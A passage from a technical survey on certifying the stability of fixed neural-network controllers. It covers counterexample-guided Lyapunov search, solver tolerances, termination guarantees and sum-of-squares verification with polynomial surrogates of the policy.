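Li and colleagues tested how much a loop can do from a poor start. Their full method has two stages. The first trains the policy and V on states from inside and outside the current estimate of the region of attraction, and enlarges the training region as simulated trajectories reach farther. The second is a loop that uses PGD to find counterexamples. They compared the full method with each stage alone on a cart and pole and on a two-dimensional quadrotor. The success rates were the same for both systems, except that they did not attempt a proof for the full method on the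 quadrotor:

| Training | Formal proof | PGD finds no violation | Simulated trajectories converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| First stage only | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Both stages | 100% (cart and pole) | 100% | 100% |

Li and colleagues explain that without a good start, the learner cannot easily eliminate the counterexamples, which accumulate. But in this experiment the policy and V were trained together. With the loop alone, even the simulated trajectories failed, so the networks had not learned to stabilize the system over the claimed region. A user with a good frozen policy already has that part of the problem solved. The experiment does not show whether a loop could then find V, because the second stage also adjusted the policy.

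On a three-dimensional quadrotor with 12 state variables, the first stage consistently produced a working policy, but longer PGD searches often found counterexamples even after a prolonged second stage.

### Counterexamples near the target

Cutting boxes into smaller ones does not help right next to the target, where the decrease in V vanishes. In the earlier linear loop with the valid choice p = 8, V changes by −0.75x₁² + 2x₁x₂ − 2x₂². On the small square where both coordinates lie between 0 and h, an interval solver that bounds each term separately computes upper bounds of 0, 2h² and 0. Their sum is positive, so the solver cuts the square into four. The quarter that contains the target still has a positive upper bound, h²/2, and the same happens after every further cut.

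A separate argument therefore has to cover a small ball around the target. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* linearizes the closed loop, finds a quadratic xᵀPx that decreases near the target, and computes the distance within which the linear part outweighs the rest. If the excluded ball fits inside a sublevel set of this quadratic within that distance, the two proofs leave no gap between them. The method requires the closed loop to be twice differentiable near the target, so it does not apply if there is a ReLU kink there. It also estimates the curvature of the dynamics from densely sampled states, so the local argument is not fully rigorous unless a proved bound replaces that estimate.

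If the ball is too large or the linearization is not stable, the method rejects the policy and retrains both networks. With a frozen policy, the user can only try a smaller ball or a better local bound. If the linearization has an eigenvalue with a positive real part, the target is unstable, no V exists, and the search should stop. The linearization and its quadratic don't depend on the neural V, so the user can compute them once before the loop starts.

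### Solver tolerance

If dReal reports no violation, the condition is proved, but a reported violation may only mean that the condition comes within a tolerance δ of failing. In the example with p = 8, V falls by as little as 0.196‖x‖² per step, so with δ = 0.001 dReal can report violations as far as 0.07 from the target even though V decreases there. The hinge loss without a margin is zero at such a state, so adding that state to the training set changes nothing, and the loop can repeat the same round indefinitely.

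*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* trains V to decrease by at least a multiple of ‖x‖² and warns against choosing this margin too small for the solver's tolerance. Multiplying V by 100 also shrinks the affected radius tenfold. A policy that converges faster shrinks it too, but by less. With V = x₁² + x₂², the revised policy u = −0.5x₁ − 2x₂ roughly halves the radius, to about 0.037. Keeping the policy frozen is therefore not much of a handicap here, since V can be rescaled instead.

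A tolerance can also make a verifier accept an invalid candidate. In an example from the α,β-CROWN tutorial, the verifier checks that V(F(x)) − 0.9V(x) is below 10⁻⁶ instead of at most zero, which proves that V decreases only where V exceeds 10⁻⁵. In the non-terminating example, a check that allowed V to rise by up to 10⁻⁶ on the unit disk would accept the fifth candidate, which is still invalid.

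### Timeouts, and policies trained to be easy to verify

A verifier may also run out of time without finding either a proof or a counterexample, which leaves the learner with no new state to train on. The main reason is the number of boxes. Dividing each variable's range into ten gives 100 boxes with two variables and 100 million with eight. One of Shi and colleagues' proofs, for a quadrotor with eight variables (counting the errors in its state estimate), required about 2.7 billion boxes.

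Shi and colleagues argue that ordinary loops make this problem worse. Training on individual counterexamples removes violations but does not tighten the verifier's bounds, so verifying a correct V may still take an enormous number of cuts. Their method, CT-BaB, instead trains on boxes that cover the region, and its loss is the verifier's upper bound on the violation in each box. Gradient descent can lower this bound because it is differentiable in the network weights. During training, the method cuts each failing box in two. For the quadrotor with six state variables, the training set grew from 46,336 boxes to 29 million, and by the end 95.6 percent of them passed without further cutting.

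Shi and colleagues compared the result with the networks that Yang and colleagues had trained using PGD counterexamples:

| Quadrotor | Verification time, PGD loop | Verification time, CT-BaB | Certified volume, PGD loop | Certified volume, CT-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy sees the full state | 1.1 hours | 49 seconds | 3.29 | 54.39 |
| Policy sees only sensor readings | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

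The CT-BaB times depend partly on giving the verifier the boxes from training. Without them, the first proof took 144 seconds and the second had not finished after 12 hours.

CT-BaB changes the policy as well as V, so it can't be used unmodified with a frozen policy. A user could still train V alone on the verifier's bounds, but only more cuts could reduce the looseness that comes from the policy's own layers. Shi and colleagues always trained both networks, so their results don't show how much of the speedup training V alone could provide. Yang and colleagues penalize large weights to make verification easier, but this penalty can't shrink the weights of a frozen policy.

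### The spacecraft experiment

Mandal and colleagues set out to verify a reinforcement-learning policy that docks one spacecraft with another. The state has two position coordinates and two velocities. Their certificate proves that the spacecraft reaches a square 0.7 meters wide around the target and avoids unsafe states on the way. Because the target is a region and not a point, V can fall by a fixed amount at every step outside it, which avoids the vanishing decrease described above. The policy has 40 ReLU units and V has 60. The condition contains V at two successive states, so the verifier Marabou has to handle 160 units at once.

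They compared three kinds of certificate. In the plain version, the network has to learn all the conditions. The filtered version fixes V at −10 in the goal region and 1.2 in the unsafe region, so that the network has to learn only the values in between. The compositional version is a chain of filtered certificates, each of which proves that the spacecraft reaches the region the previous one covers. Each loop had 12 hours, with five trials per task:

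| Starting positions, in meters | Plain | Filtered | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 2 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | not needed |
| −3 to 3 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| −4 to 4 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| −5 to 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| −11 to 11 | not tried | not tried | 5 of 5 |

The plain version's only success was on the smallest region, from −1 to 1. The compositional figures make the method look somewhat better than it is, because they count only the last stage of each chain, after the earlier stages had succeeded. The five-stage chain for −11 to 11 starts with the filtered certificate for −3 to 3, a step that succeeded in only two of five trials. The fastest complete chain took about 5.7 hours.

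The loop retrained the policy along with V in every round, so it did not verify the original policy. This retraining may have been essential. Before the loop, policies with two layers of 16 or 32 units docked in all 4,000 simulated runs but obeyed the speed limit in only 30 and 5 percent of them, respectively. A policy that breaks the limit from some starting state has no certificate for a region containing that state, so a loop that kept such a policy frozen would never finish. The compositional version trains a separate policy for each stage, but the same chain of regions could in principle certify a single frozen policy, with a new V for each stage.

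### Loops with a frozen policy

The fixed-policy runs of Žikelić and colleagues and of Edwards and colleagues, described in the second section, also used counterexample-guided loops, and most of them finished. But the systems had only two state variables, and the policy in Edwards and colleagues' runs was linear, so these runs are weak evidence about whether such loops finish for frozen neural policies on systems as large as the spacecraft or the quadrotors.

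## Loops that are guaranteed to stop

In the example that never finished, the learner always chose the smallest p that the counterexamples allowed. If it instead chooses a value from the middle of the allowed range, the same search ends in two rounds.

### Halving an interval

The closed-loop matrix again has rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), and the family is V = x₁² + px₂², now with p between 0 and 12. The learner starts at the midpoint, p = 6. Suppose the verifier returns the state (1, 1). The next state is (2.5, 0.5), and V rises from 7 to 7.75. For general p, V goes from 1 + p to 6.25 + 0.25p, so it decreases only if p > 7. This leaves the values between 7 and 12, and their midpoint, 9.5, is valid because it is above 64/9, or about 7.11.

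The loop would have stopped just as soon with any other counterexample. Because the decrease condition is linear in p, a counterexample rules out the failed candidate and everything on one side of it, which is at least half of the interval. Counterexamples never rule out valid values, so the interval always contains the valid range from 7.11 to 12, which has length 4.89. Two failures would leave an interval of at most length 3, so at most one candidate can fail.

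A cut stays correct for the rest of the search only because the policy is fixed. Under the revised policy u = −0.5x₁ − 2x₂, the state (1, 1) moves to (0.5, 0.5) and V falls for every positive p. The old cut at 7 would then exclude valid candidates such as 6. In joint synthesis, a learner would need to recompute its cuts whenever the policy changed, and the allowed set could grow again.

### Several coefficients

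With r coefficients, the allowed set is an r-dimensional polytope, and the learner needs a substitute for the midpoint. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan (2017), in *Learning Lyapunov (Potential) Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations*, use the center of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the polytope. They cite a theorem that a cut through this center, or beyond it, leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/r of the volume. (That factor is too optimistic for one or two coefficients. With r = 1 it would leave nothing, whereas a cut at the midpoint leaves half.)

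Suppose every set of coefficients within a distance δ of some point gives a valid V. No cut can remove any part of that ball, so the loop must succeed before the remaining volume falls below the ball's. This limits the number of rounds to roughly r² log(Δ/δ), where Δ is the radius of a ball as large as the initial set.

Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan tested the method with quadratic V. A bicycle model with four state variables took 51 rounds and 9 minutes, and a model of two bicycles, with eight variables, took 536 rounds and about five hours. The number of coefficients, r, rose from 10 to 36, so r² grew 13-fold, while the number of rounds grew about 10.5-fold.

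They wanted to replace an expensive controller with a simpler one, so their verifier accepts V if at each state some permitted action lowers it. For a frozen policy, the verifier would have to check the policy's own action. The limit on rounds would still apply, because the learner's cuts already use the action that the existing controller takes at each counterexample. An exact check is NP-hard even for polynomials, so they use a semidefinite relaxation, which can reject a valid V. Their loop still stops, but it can succeed only with a V that passes this stricter test.

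The guarantee depends on choosing a central point. *Symbolic Reduction for Formal Synthesis of Global Lyapunov Functions* (2025) describes a simpler loop that finds coefficients by linear programming and adds each counterexample as a new constraint. Linear programs often return a corner of the allowed set. The next cut may then remove very little of the set, so the volume argument does not apply.

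### A frozen ReLU controller

Chen and colleagues built a search loop that is guaranteed to stop for a fixed ReLU controller. The plant is piecewise affine, meaning that the state space is divided into polytopes and the next state is Aᵢx + Bᵢu + cᵢ in the i-th polytope. The loop searches for a Lyapunov function among the quadratics xᵀPx, with P between zero and the identity matrix I.

In each round, the learner proposes the P that minimizes

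−Σ log(V(x) − V(F(x))) − log det P − log det(I − P),

where the sum runs over the counterexamples so far. Each term tends to infinity at one boundary of the allowed set, so the minimizer, called the analytic center, stays away from all of them. With no counterexamples, it is P = I/2. In the example with one coefficient, the corresponding function is −log p − log(12 − p), with its minimum at 6. The counterexample (1, 1) adds −log(0.75p − 5.25), which moves the minimum to 9.81, also a valid choice. If no P satisfies all the constraints, the loop stops.

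The verifier maximizes the change in V with a mixed-integer program, as in the previous section. The program has one binary variable for each neuron and one for each piece of the plant. The solver can stop early once it finds a state where V fails to decrease, because every counterexample gives a valid cut.

The program leaves out a small box around the target. Chen and colleagues choose the box so that the closed loop is linear inside it, and they check the eigenvalues there separately. If V is quadratic, the verifier's result on the edge of the box is already enough, because scaling a state by t multiplies the drop in V by t². V therefore decreases throughout the box if it decreases on the edge. Such a box exists only if the closed loop has no kink at the target. Chen and colleagues also adjust the network's output bias after training to make π(0) = 0. This is a small edit, but it means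 the policy is not strictly frozen.

### The termination theorem

If the valid matrices include a ball of radius ε, the loop finds one within a constant times n³/ε² rounds, where n is the number of state variables. The proof compares two bounds on the learner's minimum after k cuts. Every constraint, scaled to a standard size, has at least ε of slack at the center of the ball, so each logarithmic term is at most log(1/ε) there and the minimum is at most about k log(1/ε). But the cuts also shrink the allowed set, which forces the minimum to grow at least in proportion to (k/2) log(k/n³). This lower bound would exceed the upper bound once k passed n³/ε², so the loop must stop before then.

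The theorem assumes that the valid set contains a ball, meaning that it is full-dimensional. This assumption is mild. If one P satisfies the strict inequalities on a closed, bounded region that excludes the box, the drop in V has a positive minimum there, so slightly different matrices satisfy them too. A ball therefore exists whenever a certificate does, but neither its radius nor the number of rounds is known in advance.

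If there is no certificate, the theorem guarantees nothing. With p capped at 64/9, for example, even a learner that picks midpoints would never finish.

### Piecewise quadratic functions and running times

When no quadratic function of x works, or the certified region is too small, Chen and colleagues use V(x) = zᵀPz, where z = (x, F(x)) contains the current state and the next one. With two state variables, P has ten coefficients instead of three, but V can have as many pieces as the closed loop. The cuts remain linear in P because x, F(x) and F(F(x)) are known numbers for a fixed policy. But the verifier needs two copies of the network.

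They tested both families on two systems with two state variables each. The networks had learned to imitate model predictive controllers. For each family, Chen and colleagues looked for the largest scaled copy of a reference region on which the loop succeeded:

| System | Policy network | Family | Scale of region | Rounds | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 3 layers of 10 neurons | Quadratic | 0.89 | 10 | 9.8 s |
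| Double integrator | 3 layers of 10 neurons | Piecewise quadratic | 1.00 | 5 | 51.4 s |
| Pendulum next to an elastic wall | 2 layers of 20 neurons | Quadratic | 0.81 | 10 | 9.9 s |
| Pendulum next to an elastic wall | 2 layers of 20 neurons | Piecewise quadratic | 1.00 | 9 | 124.2 s |

The larger family covered the whole reference region in both cases, but the time per round rose from about 1 second to between 10 and 14 seconds. The certified region of attraction is a sublevel set inside the scaled region. For the double integrator, Chen and colleagues also tried a projection step that corrects the network's action whenever the state would otherwise leave the reference region. This step changes the overall policy without changing the network's weights, and with it they could certify the entire region in 5 rounds and 64.5 seconds.

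All these runs finished far sooner than the theorem guarantees. With n = 2 and ε = 0.05, n³/ε² is 3,200. But the final margins were small. In the quadratic run for the double integrator, the verifier's maximum was −7.1 × 10⁻⁷, at a state on the edge of the excluded box where V falls by about 1.3 percent. The solver, Gurobi, works with rounded numbers, so margins this small require tight tolerances. A follow-up paper, *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems* (Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020), sets the tolerances to 10⁻⁹ and accepts V only if the maximum is below −10⁻⁸.

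The follow-up also extends z to the next k states, where k is the order of the family. The five-term sum W from the second section has order 4, with P equal to the identity. If a loop is exponentially stable on a bounded region that trajectories never leave, a long enough sum of this kind is a certificate, so some order must work. But a user who tries the orders one after another could search forever at one that contains no certificate.

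That did not happen in a test on a model predictive controller with 211 affine pieces. The loop took 4 rounds and 1.7 seconds to prove that order 0 contains no certificate, and 7 rounds and 28.3 seconds to prove the same for order 1. At order 2 it found a certificate in 14 rounds, but this took 4,380 seconds. Describing the same controller with 64 yes-or-no variables instead of 211 reduced the time to 369 seconds, even though the number of rounds rose to 20. The theorem limits only the number of rounds, while the time depends mostly on the verifier.

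An older method based on matrix inequalities found a discontinuous V for this controller in only 39 seconds. But it failed on a system with four state variables, where the loop succeeded in 9 rounds and 681 seconds. The termination theorem holds for any exact verifier, so a faster one could replace the mixed-integer program. Yarbrough and colleagues, for example, enumerate the regions on which a ReLU network is affine.

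### Polyhedral functions

A polyhedral function is the largest of m linear functions, V(x) = max(c₁ᵀx, …, c_mᵀx). In *Learning fixed-complexity polyhedral Lyapunov functions from counterexamples*, Berger and Sankaranarayanan (2022) search this family for a Lyapunov function for continuous-time systems that follow a different linear equation in each of several cones. A linear plant under a ReLU policy without biases is one such system.

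The family is useful for one of their examples, a system that has no polynomial Lyapunov function on the whole plane but has a polyhedral one with four pieces. A trajectory that starts at (s, 0) reaches (−1.01s, 0) half a turn later. Far from the target, a positive polynomial takes nearly the same value at opposite points, so it would rise along this path.

When V is the maximum of m pieces, it is no longer linear in its coefficients. If V fails at a state where piece i is the largest, the learner can make piece i positive and decreasing there, or raise any of the other m − 1 pieces above it. Each repair is a linear constraint, but the coefficients that satisfy at least one of them do not form a convex set. Berger and Sankaranarayanan prove that deciding whether a certificate exists is NP-hard even with two pieces.

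Their algorithm explores a tree with one branch for each possible repair. Within a branch, the allowed set is convex and the ellipsoid argument applies. The basic version may run forever. The terminating version limits the depth of the tree by abandoning a branch once its allowed set no longer contains a ball of radius ε. With eight pieces, two state variables and ε = 0.01, the limit is about 1,140 levels, each of which can multiply the number of branches by eight. An example of this size took about 60 seconds with a method that has a weaker guarantee and uses the center of the largest ball instead of the ellipsoid.

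Neural candidates are also nonlinear in their weights. Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Geometry-based ReLU Lyapunov Function and Controller Synthesis*, discuss an earlier method that adds neurons to V where the conditions fail. A new neuron can also change V elsewhere, so adding one does not guarantee progress. Wayment and colleagues instead write V as the difference of two maxima of linear functions, a family that is easier to expand because a designer can add terms. V is still not linear in its coefficients, so the cutting-plane argument does not cover it.

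### Black-box systems

Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga (2025), in *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis*, keep the analytic-center learner but do without the equations and the network's weights. Their user must be able to measure the direction of motion F(x) at any chosen state and must know a Lipschitz bound L, which limits how fast F can change between states. If a measurement at x̄ gives the direction ȳ, then at any other state x

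∇V(x) · F(x) ≤ ∇V(x) · ȳ + L‖∇V(x)‖‖x − x̄‖.

Where the right-hand side is negative, V must decrease. The verifier divides the region into simplices (triangles in two dimensions) with measured states at their corners. It takes new measurements where the existing ones are not enough to determine whether V decreases.

The number of measurements needed grows with L. Suppose the hidden system is ẋ = −x and V = x²/2. A measurement at x̄ > 0 then proves the decrease only within x̄/L of x̄. Covering the interval from 0.1 to 1 takes 12 measurements if the known bound is L = 10, but about 11,500 if it is L = 10,000.

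Hsieh and colleagues saw this effect with two frozen neural controllers. They used 9,825 measurements to certify one that steers a unicycle along a path. For the other, a pendulum controller, L was on the order of 10,000 because the network reacts very sharply. The method stopped without deciding after 78,182 measurements, although a separate check using the equations showed that its candidate was valid. Runs on three-dimensional systems sometimes exceeded the limit of 500,000 measurements.

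The learner was rarely the bottleneck, since no successful run needed more than seven candidates. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than this performance suggests. Hsieh and colleagues capped the search at 40 candidates. For a quadratic V in two variables, if all 40 fail, their formula rules out only balls of valid coefficients of radius 0.45 or more, while the largest ball that fits in the initial set has radius 0.5. Ruling out a ball of radius 0.05 would take about 47,000 candidates.

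### What "none found" means

If the constraints from the counterexamples contradict each other, no member of the family satisfies the conditions the verifier checks. If the loop stops because the allowed set has become too small, it has ruled out only certificates that stay valid under every change of size ε in their coefficients.

Suppose the one-coefficient family allows p up to 7.2, so only values between 7.11 and 7.2 are valid. The user sets the loop to stop once the remaining interval is shorter than 0.2, and the verifier returns the worst state on the unit circle each time. The candidates 3.6 and 6.73 fail and leave an interval of length 0.12, so the loop stops and reports that it found no certificate, even though the next midpoint, 7.14, would have been one.

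A smaller ε makes such misses less likely but raises the limit on rounds. Halving ε adds a fixed number of rounds to the ellipsoid bound and quadruples the analytic-center bound. For a black-box system, a search may also fail because the measurements were too far apart.

None of these outcomes shows that the policy is unstable. The model predictive controller with 211 pieces had no certificate of order 0 or 1, yet its closed loop was stable.

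## Replacing the controller with a polynomial for sum-of-squares search

The search loops in the last two sections call a verifier for every candidate. Sum-of-squares (SOS) methods can find V and prove the Lyapunov conditions in one convex computation, but they need a polynomial closed loop. A neural policy is not a polynomial, so the usual approach is to fit a polynomial to it and analyze the resulting closed loop.

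### Proving that a polynomial is never negative

A polynomial is a sum of squares if it equals r₁² + … + r_m² for some polynomials rᵢ, which makes it nonnegative everywhere. To look for the squares, we can write the polynomial as zᵀQz, where z lists the monomials of degree up to half the polynomial's and Q is a symmetric matrix. For x⁴ − x² + 1, z = (1, x, x²). The x² term can come from x times x or from 1 times x², so many matrices Q fit, all with rows (1, 0, −c), (0, 2c − 1, 0) and (−c, 0, 1) for some number c.

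With c = 0, Q has a −1 on its diagonal, so it is not positive semidefinite and does not give a sum of squares. For any c between 1/2 and 1, Q is positive semidefinite, and factoring it gives the squares. For example, c = 1 gives (x² − 1)² + x².

Each coefficient of the polynomial is a sum of entries of Q, so matching coefficients gives linear equations in those entries. Finding a positive semidefinite Q that satisfies them is a semidefinite program. Newton, Xiong and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Design of Rational Polynomial State Feedback Controllers* that deciding whether a polynomial is nonnegative is NP-hard. The sum-of-squares test is easier, so it has to miss some nonnegative polynomials. The best-known example is x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1, which is never negative but is not a sum of squares.

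In a Lyapunov search, V is a polynomial with unknown coefficients. If the closed loop F is a known polynomial, the coefficients of −∇V · F, or of V(x) − V(F(x)) in discrete time, are linear in those unknowns. The user requires V − ε‖x‖² and −∇V · F − ε‖x‖² to be sums of squares for a small ε > 0. One semidefinite program then finds V and the matrices that prove both conditions. *SOSTOOLS Version 4.00 Sum of Squares Optimization Toolbox for MATLAB*, the manual for a free toolbox, lists this search among the standard applications.

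### Restricting a condition to a region

These conditions must hold over the whole state space, which is usually too strict. Suppose q(x) has to be nonnegative only where g(x) ≥ 0. Then we only need to find a sum of squares s, called a multiplier, such that q − s·g is also a sum of squares. This guarantees that q ≥ s·g ≥ 0 wherever g ≥ 0, but allows q to be negative elsewhere, since s·g can be negative there.

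Take Tedrake's system from the first section, ẋ = −x + x³ with V = x²/2, where V falls at the rate x² − x⁴. This is negative for |x| > 1, so it is not a sum of squares. For the region |x| ≤ r, let g = r² − x² and s = x². Then

x² − x⁴ − x²(r² − x²) = (1 − r²)x²,

which is a sum of squares for every r up to 1 and proves strict decrease for every r below 1.

A region defined by several inequalities needs one multiplier for each. The multiplier for an equation h(x) = 0 can be any polynomial, because its product with h is zero wherever the equation holds.

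### Where convexity ends

On a fixed region such as a box, g is known, so V and the multipliers appear linearly and one semidefinite program finds them all. But a region of attraction is a sublevel set V ≤ ρ, and enlarging it means letting the region depend on V. The condition is then that

−∇V · F − s·(ρ − V)

be a sum of squares, and it contains the product of the unknowns s and V. If V = ax² and s = bx², for example, the product contains ab, and the problem is no longer convex.

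Solvers therefore alternate between two steps:

1. Hold V fixed and find the largest ρ for which a multiplier s exists. Each trial value of ρ requires one semidefinite program, and bisection narrows down the largest.
2. Hold s and ρ fixed and find a new V whose sublevel set contains as large a ball as possible.

A demonstration in the toolbox *SOSOPT* (2013) estimates a region of attraction as in the first step, taking V from the linearization of the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-variable test system. For loops with neural controllers, *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) also uses semidefinite programs to search for a Lyapunov function and an inner estimate of the region of attraction that it gives. Each step of the alternation is convex, but the search can stall at a region smaller than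 the best one. Newton and colleagues warn that such iterative schemes usually have no guarantee of optimality and that their results can depend on the starting point.

When V is fixed, moving the multiplier makes the bisection unnecessary. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, use a condition of the form

s·(∇V · F) + (ρ − V)‖x‖² ≤ 0 for every x,

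which is linear in s and ρ together. Wherever V < ρ and x is not zero, the second term is positive, so ∇V · F must be negative. In Tedrake's example with s = 1/2, the left side simplifies to (ρ − 1/2)x². The largest valid ρ is therefore 1/2, and V < 1/2 is exactly the region of attraction, (−1, 1).

Another formulation avoids alternation. *Convex computation of regions of attraction from data using Sums-of-Squares programming* (Khattabi, Tacchi-Bénard and Olaru, 2025) builds on a method that uses convex optimization to approximate the set of states that reach a target set at a given time T. The method's outer approximations converge to the true set, and applying the method to the complement gives inner approximations. But the result covers only a finite time, so it does not prove that the state settles at the target.

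### Substituting a polynomial for the network

Coefficient matching fails for a tanh network because no finite list of monomials can express it. A ReLU unit is polynomial on each side of its kink but not across it, since a polynomial that is zero for all negative z is zero everywhere. ReLU networks do have an exact description by polynomial equations and inequalities, which *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) uses. The alternative that works for both kinds of network is a surrogate policy:

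1. Choose a bounded region D. The surrogate has to match the policy only there, and any certified sublevel set must lie inside D.
2. Fit a polynomial p to the policy π on D, with p(0) = 0 so that the target remains an equilibrium.
3. Substitute p for π in the dynamics, which makes the closed loop polynomial.
4. Search for V with SOS, using multipliers to restrict the conditions to D.
5. Account for the approximation error, the difference between p and π.

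The saturated scalar loop from the first section shows the first four steps. The system is xₖ₊₁ = 2xₖ + uₖ, and the policy is u = −1.5x with a limit of 1.5 on the push. On D = [−1.4, 1.4], the least-squares cubic is approximately p(x) = −1.67x + 0.29x³, so the surrogate loop is F(x) = 0.33x + 0.29x³. With V = x² and the multiplier s = 0.4x² + 0.0841x⁴,

x² − F(x)² − s·(1.96 − x²) ≈ 0.107x² + 0.044x⁴.

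The right side is a sum of squares, so V decreases throughout D under the surrogate. This does not yet prove that V decreases under the network, because the network's action differs from p by up to 0.12.

### Ways of fitting the polynomial

Least squares finds the polynomial of a given degree with the smallest average squared difference from the controller's output over sampled states. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Systems with Bayesian Neural Network Controllers*, sample states from trajectories of the closed loop, so the fit is best in the states the system visits most often. Least squares gives no bound on the error between samples.

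Approximating the policy π with a Bernstein polynomial requires no optimization, because the polynomial is a weighted average of the policy's values on a grid. In one variable on [0, 1], the Bernstein polynomial of degree d is the sum over k = 0, …, d of π(k/d) times C(d, k)xᵏ(1 − x)^(d−k), where C(d, k) is the binomial coefficient. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019) chose this method in *ReachNN* because it works for every network whose output is a Lipschitz function of its input, including networks that mix activation functions. The error tends to zero as the degree rises, and a formula bounds it in advance.

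A Taylor model consists of a polynomial and an interval that contains the error. *ReachNN* rejects Taylor models for ReLU networks because they rely on derivatives that do not exist at kinks. A Taylor polynomial can also be inaccurate for a smooth activation. For tanh, x − x³/3 + 2x⁵/15 is accurate near zero, but at x = 2 it gives 3.6 instead of 0.96.

The function max(0, x) on [−1, 1] gives a simple comparison:

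| Method | Replacement for max(0, x) | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, degree 2 | 0.094 + 0.5x + 0.469x² | 0.094 |
| Least squares, degree 2, with p(0) = 0 | 0.5x + 0.625x² | 0.125 |
| Bernstein, degree 2 | 0.25(1 + x)² | 0.25 |
| Bernstein, degree 18 | not written out | 0.093 |
| Taylor polynomial around x = 0.5 | x | 1 |
| Two pieces, split at 0 | 0 and x | 0 |

The Bernstein polynomial needs degree 18 to match the unconstrained least-squares quadratic. The first fit gives an action of 0.094 at the target, which would generally move the equilibrium, so step 2 requires p(0) = 0.

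Bernstein polynomials have a further drawback when there are several state variables. The multivariate version has a separate degree for each variable, and its total degree is the sum of these. With degree 5 in each of six variables, it needs 6⁶ = 46,656 evaluations of the network, which is manageable, but its total degree is 30. A least-squares polynomial of total degree 5 in six variables has only 462 coefficients.

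Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021) say that fitting a polynomial to the whole network does not scale beyond a few inputs. Their method, *POLAR*, passes a Taylor model through the network one layer at a time and replaces each activation with a polynomial in one variable, either Taylor or Bernstein. Terms above a chosen degree go into the error interval. Both *ReachNN* and *POLAR* predict where trajectories can go over a limited number of steps, so they can build a new approximation at each step for the states the system may have reached. A Lyapunov search needs one approximation that holds over all of D, and the same degree generally gives a larger error on a larger set.

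### Splitting the region

Partitioning D into boxes allows a separate low-degree polynomial fit on each. The search still uses a single V, but it imposes the decrease condition once per box, with separate multipliers for each. If the boxes line up with the kinks, the fit can be exact, as in the last row of the table. A network with many ReLU units usually has too many kinks for the boxes to line up with all of them.

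Wang, Huang and Zhu (2020), in *Energy-Efficient Control Adaptation with Safety Guarantees for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, measured what a partition gains. They took a fixed neural controller for a discrete-time Van der Pol oscillator, with two state variables, and approximated it with Bernstein polynomials. They scaled the control range to [−1, 1] and obtained these error bounds:

| Approximation | Degree in each variable | Error bound |
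|---|---|---|
| One polynomial | 3 | 0.27 |
| One polynomial | 5 | 0.169 |
| One polynomial | 7 | 0.163 |
| Three polynomials on a partition | 3 | 0.102 |

They then used SOS to look for a set of states that the closed loop never leaves, treating the approximation error as a disturbance. With a single polynomial of degree 3, the error was so large that the solver returned an empty set. Degree 7 gave a usable set after 41 hours, while the partition gave a larger set in about 2 hours. A polynomial of degree 7 in each of two variables has total degree 14, compared with 6 for degree 3, and in discrete time this total is multiplied by the certificate's degree. Staying in a set is a weaker property than converging to a target, but its SOS condition, like a Lyapunov condition, compares a function at successive states, so a Lyapunov search requires similar amounts of computation.

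### Rational surrogates

A ratio of polynomials can often follow a saturating policy better than a single polynomial, because its denominator keeps the output from growing. Newton and colleagues approximate tanh with

(1.7x³ + 22.7x)/(0.1x⁴ + 9.2x² + 22.7),

which gives 0.966 at x = 2, where tanh is 0.964.

The SOS formulation used by Newton and colleagues treats the action u as an additional variable. A policy u = p(x)/q(x) with q > 0 then becomes the polynomial equation q(x)u − p(x) = 0, which enters the decrease condition with its own multiplier. They use this formulation to design controllers, so p and q are unknown and they have to alternate between convex problems. If a fixed rational surrogate replaces a frozen network, p and q are known. V and all the multipliers then appear linearly when the region is fixed, so one semidefinite program is enough, although the extra variable u makes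 its matrix larger.

### The cost of degree and dimension

Q has one row for each monomial of degree up to half that of the condition, so with n variables and half-degree k it has C(n + k, k) rows. For example, a system might have six state variables, a V of degree 4 and a surrogate of degree 5.

In continuous time, let the dynamics be ẋ = f(x) + Bu, where f is cubic and the input matrix B is constant. The gradient of V has degree 3, so ∇V · f has degree 6 and ∇V · Bp has degree 3 + 5 = 8. The half-degree is 4, so Q has C(10, 4) = 210 rows. If D is a box described by one quadratic inequality per variable, the six multipliers can have degree 6, and each adds a matrix with 84 rows. An ordinary computer can solve a problem of this size.

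In discrete time, the condition contains V(F(x)), which can reach degree 4 × 5 = 20 because the surrogate gives F degree 5. The half-degree is then 10, and Q has C(16, 10) = 8,008 rows and about 32 million distinct entries. Matching coefficients produces 230,230 equations, compared with 3,003 in continuous time. A standard interior-point solver stores a matrix with one row and one column per equation. In double precision, this matrix takes about 72 megabytes in continuous time and 424 gigabytes in discrete time.

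The same formulas give the size of Q for other cases, again with a V of degree 4 and cubic dynamics:

| State variables | Degree of surrogate | Rows, continuous time | Rows, discrete time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 66 |
| 6 | 3 | 84 | 924 |
| 6 | 5 | 210 | 8,008 |
| 6 | 7 | 462 | 38,760 |
| 12 | 5 | 1,820 | 646,646 |

A more accurate surrogate therefore requires far more computation in discrete time. A simpler V reduces the computation. With six variables and a surrogate of degree 5, a quadratic V shrinks the discrete-time matrix from 8,008 rows to 462, but a quadratic certificate may not exist.

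### Deploying the surrogate instead of the network

If the owner can replace the network, the simplest option is to deploy the polynomial surrogate in its place. The certificate then applies to the policy that runs, and any difference between the surrogate and the network affects only performance. Researchers call this policy extraction.

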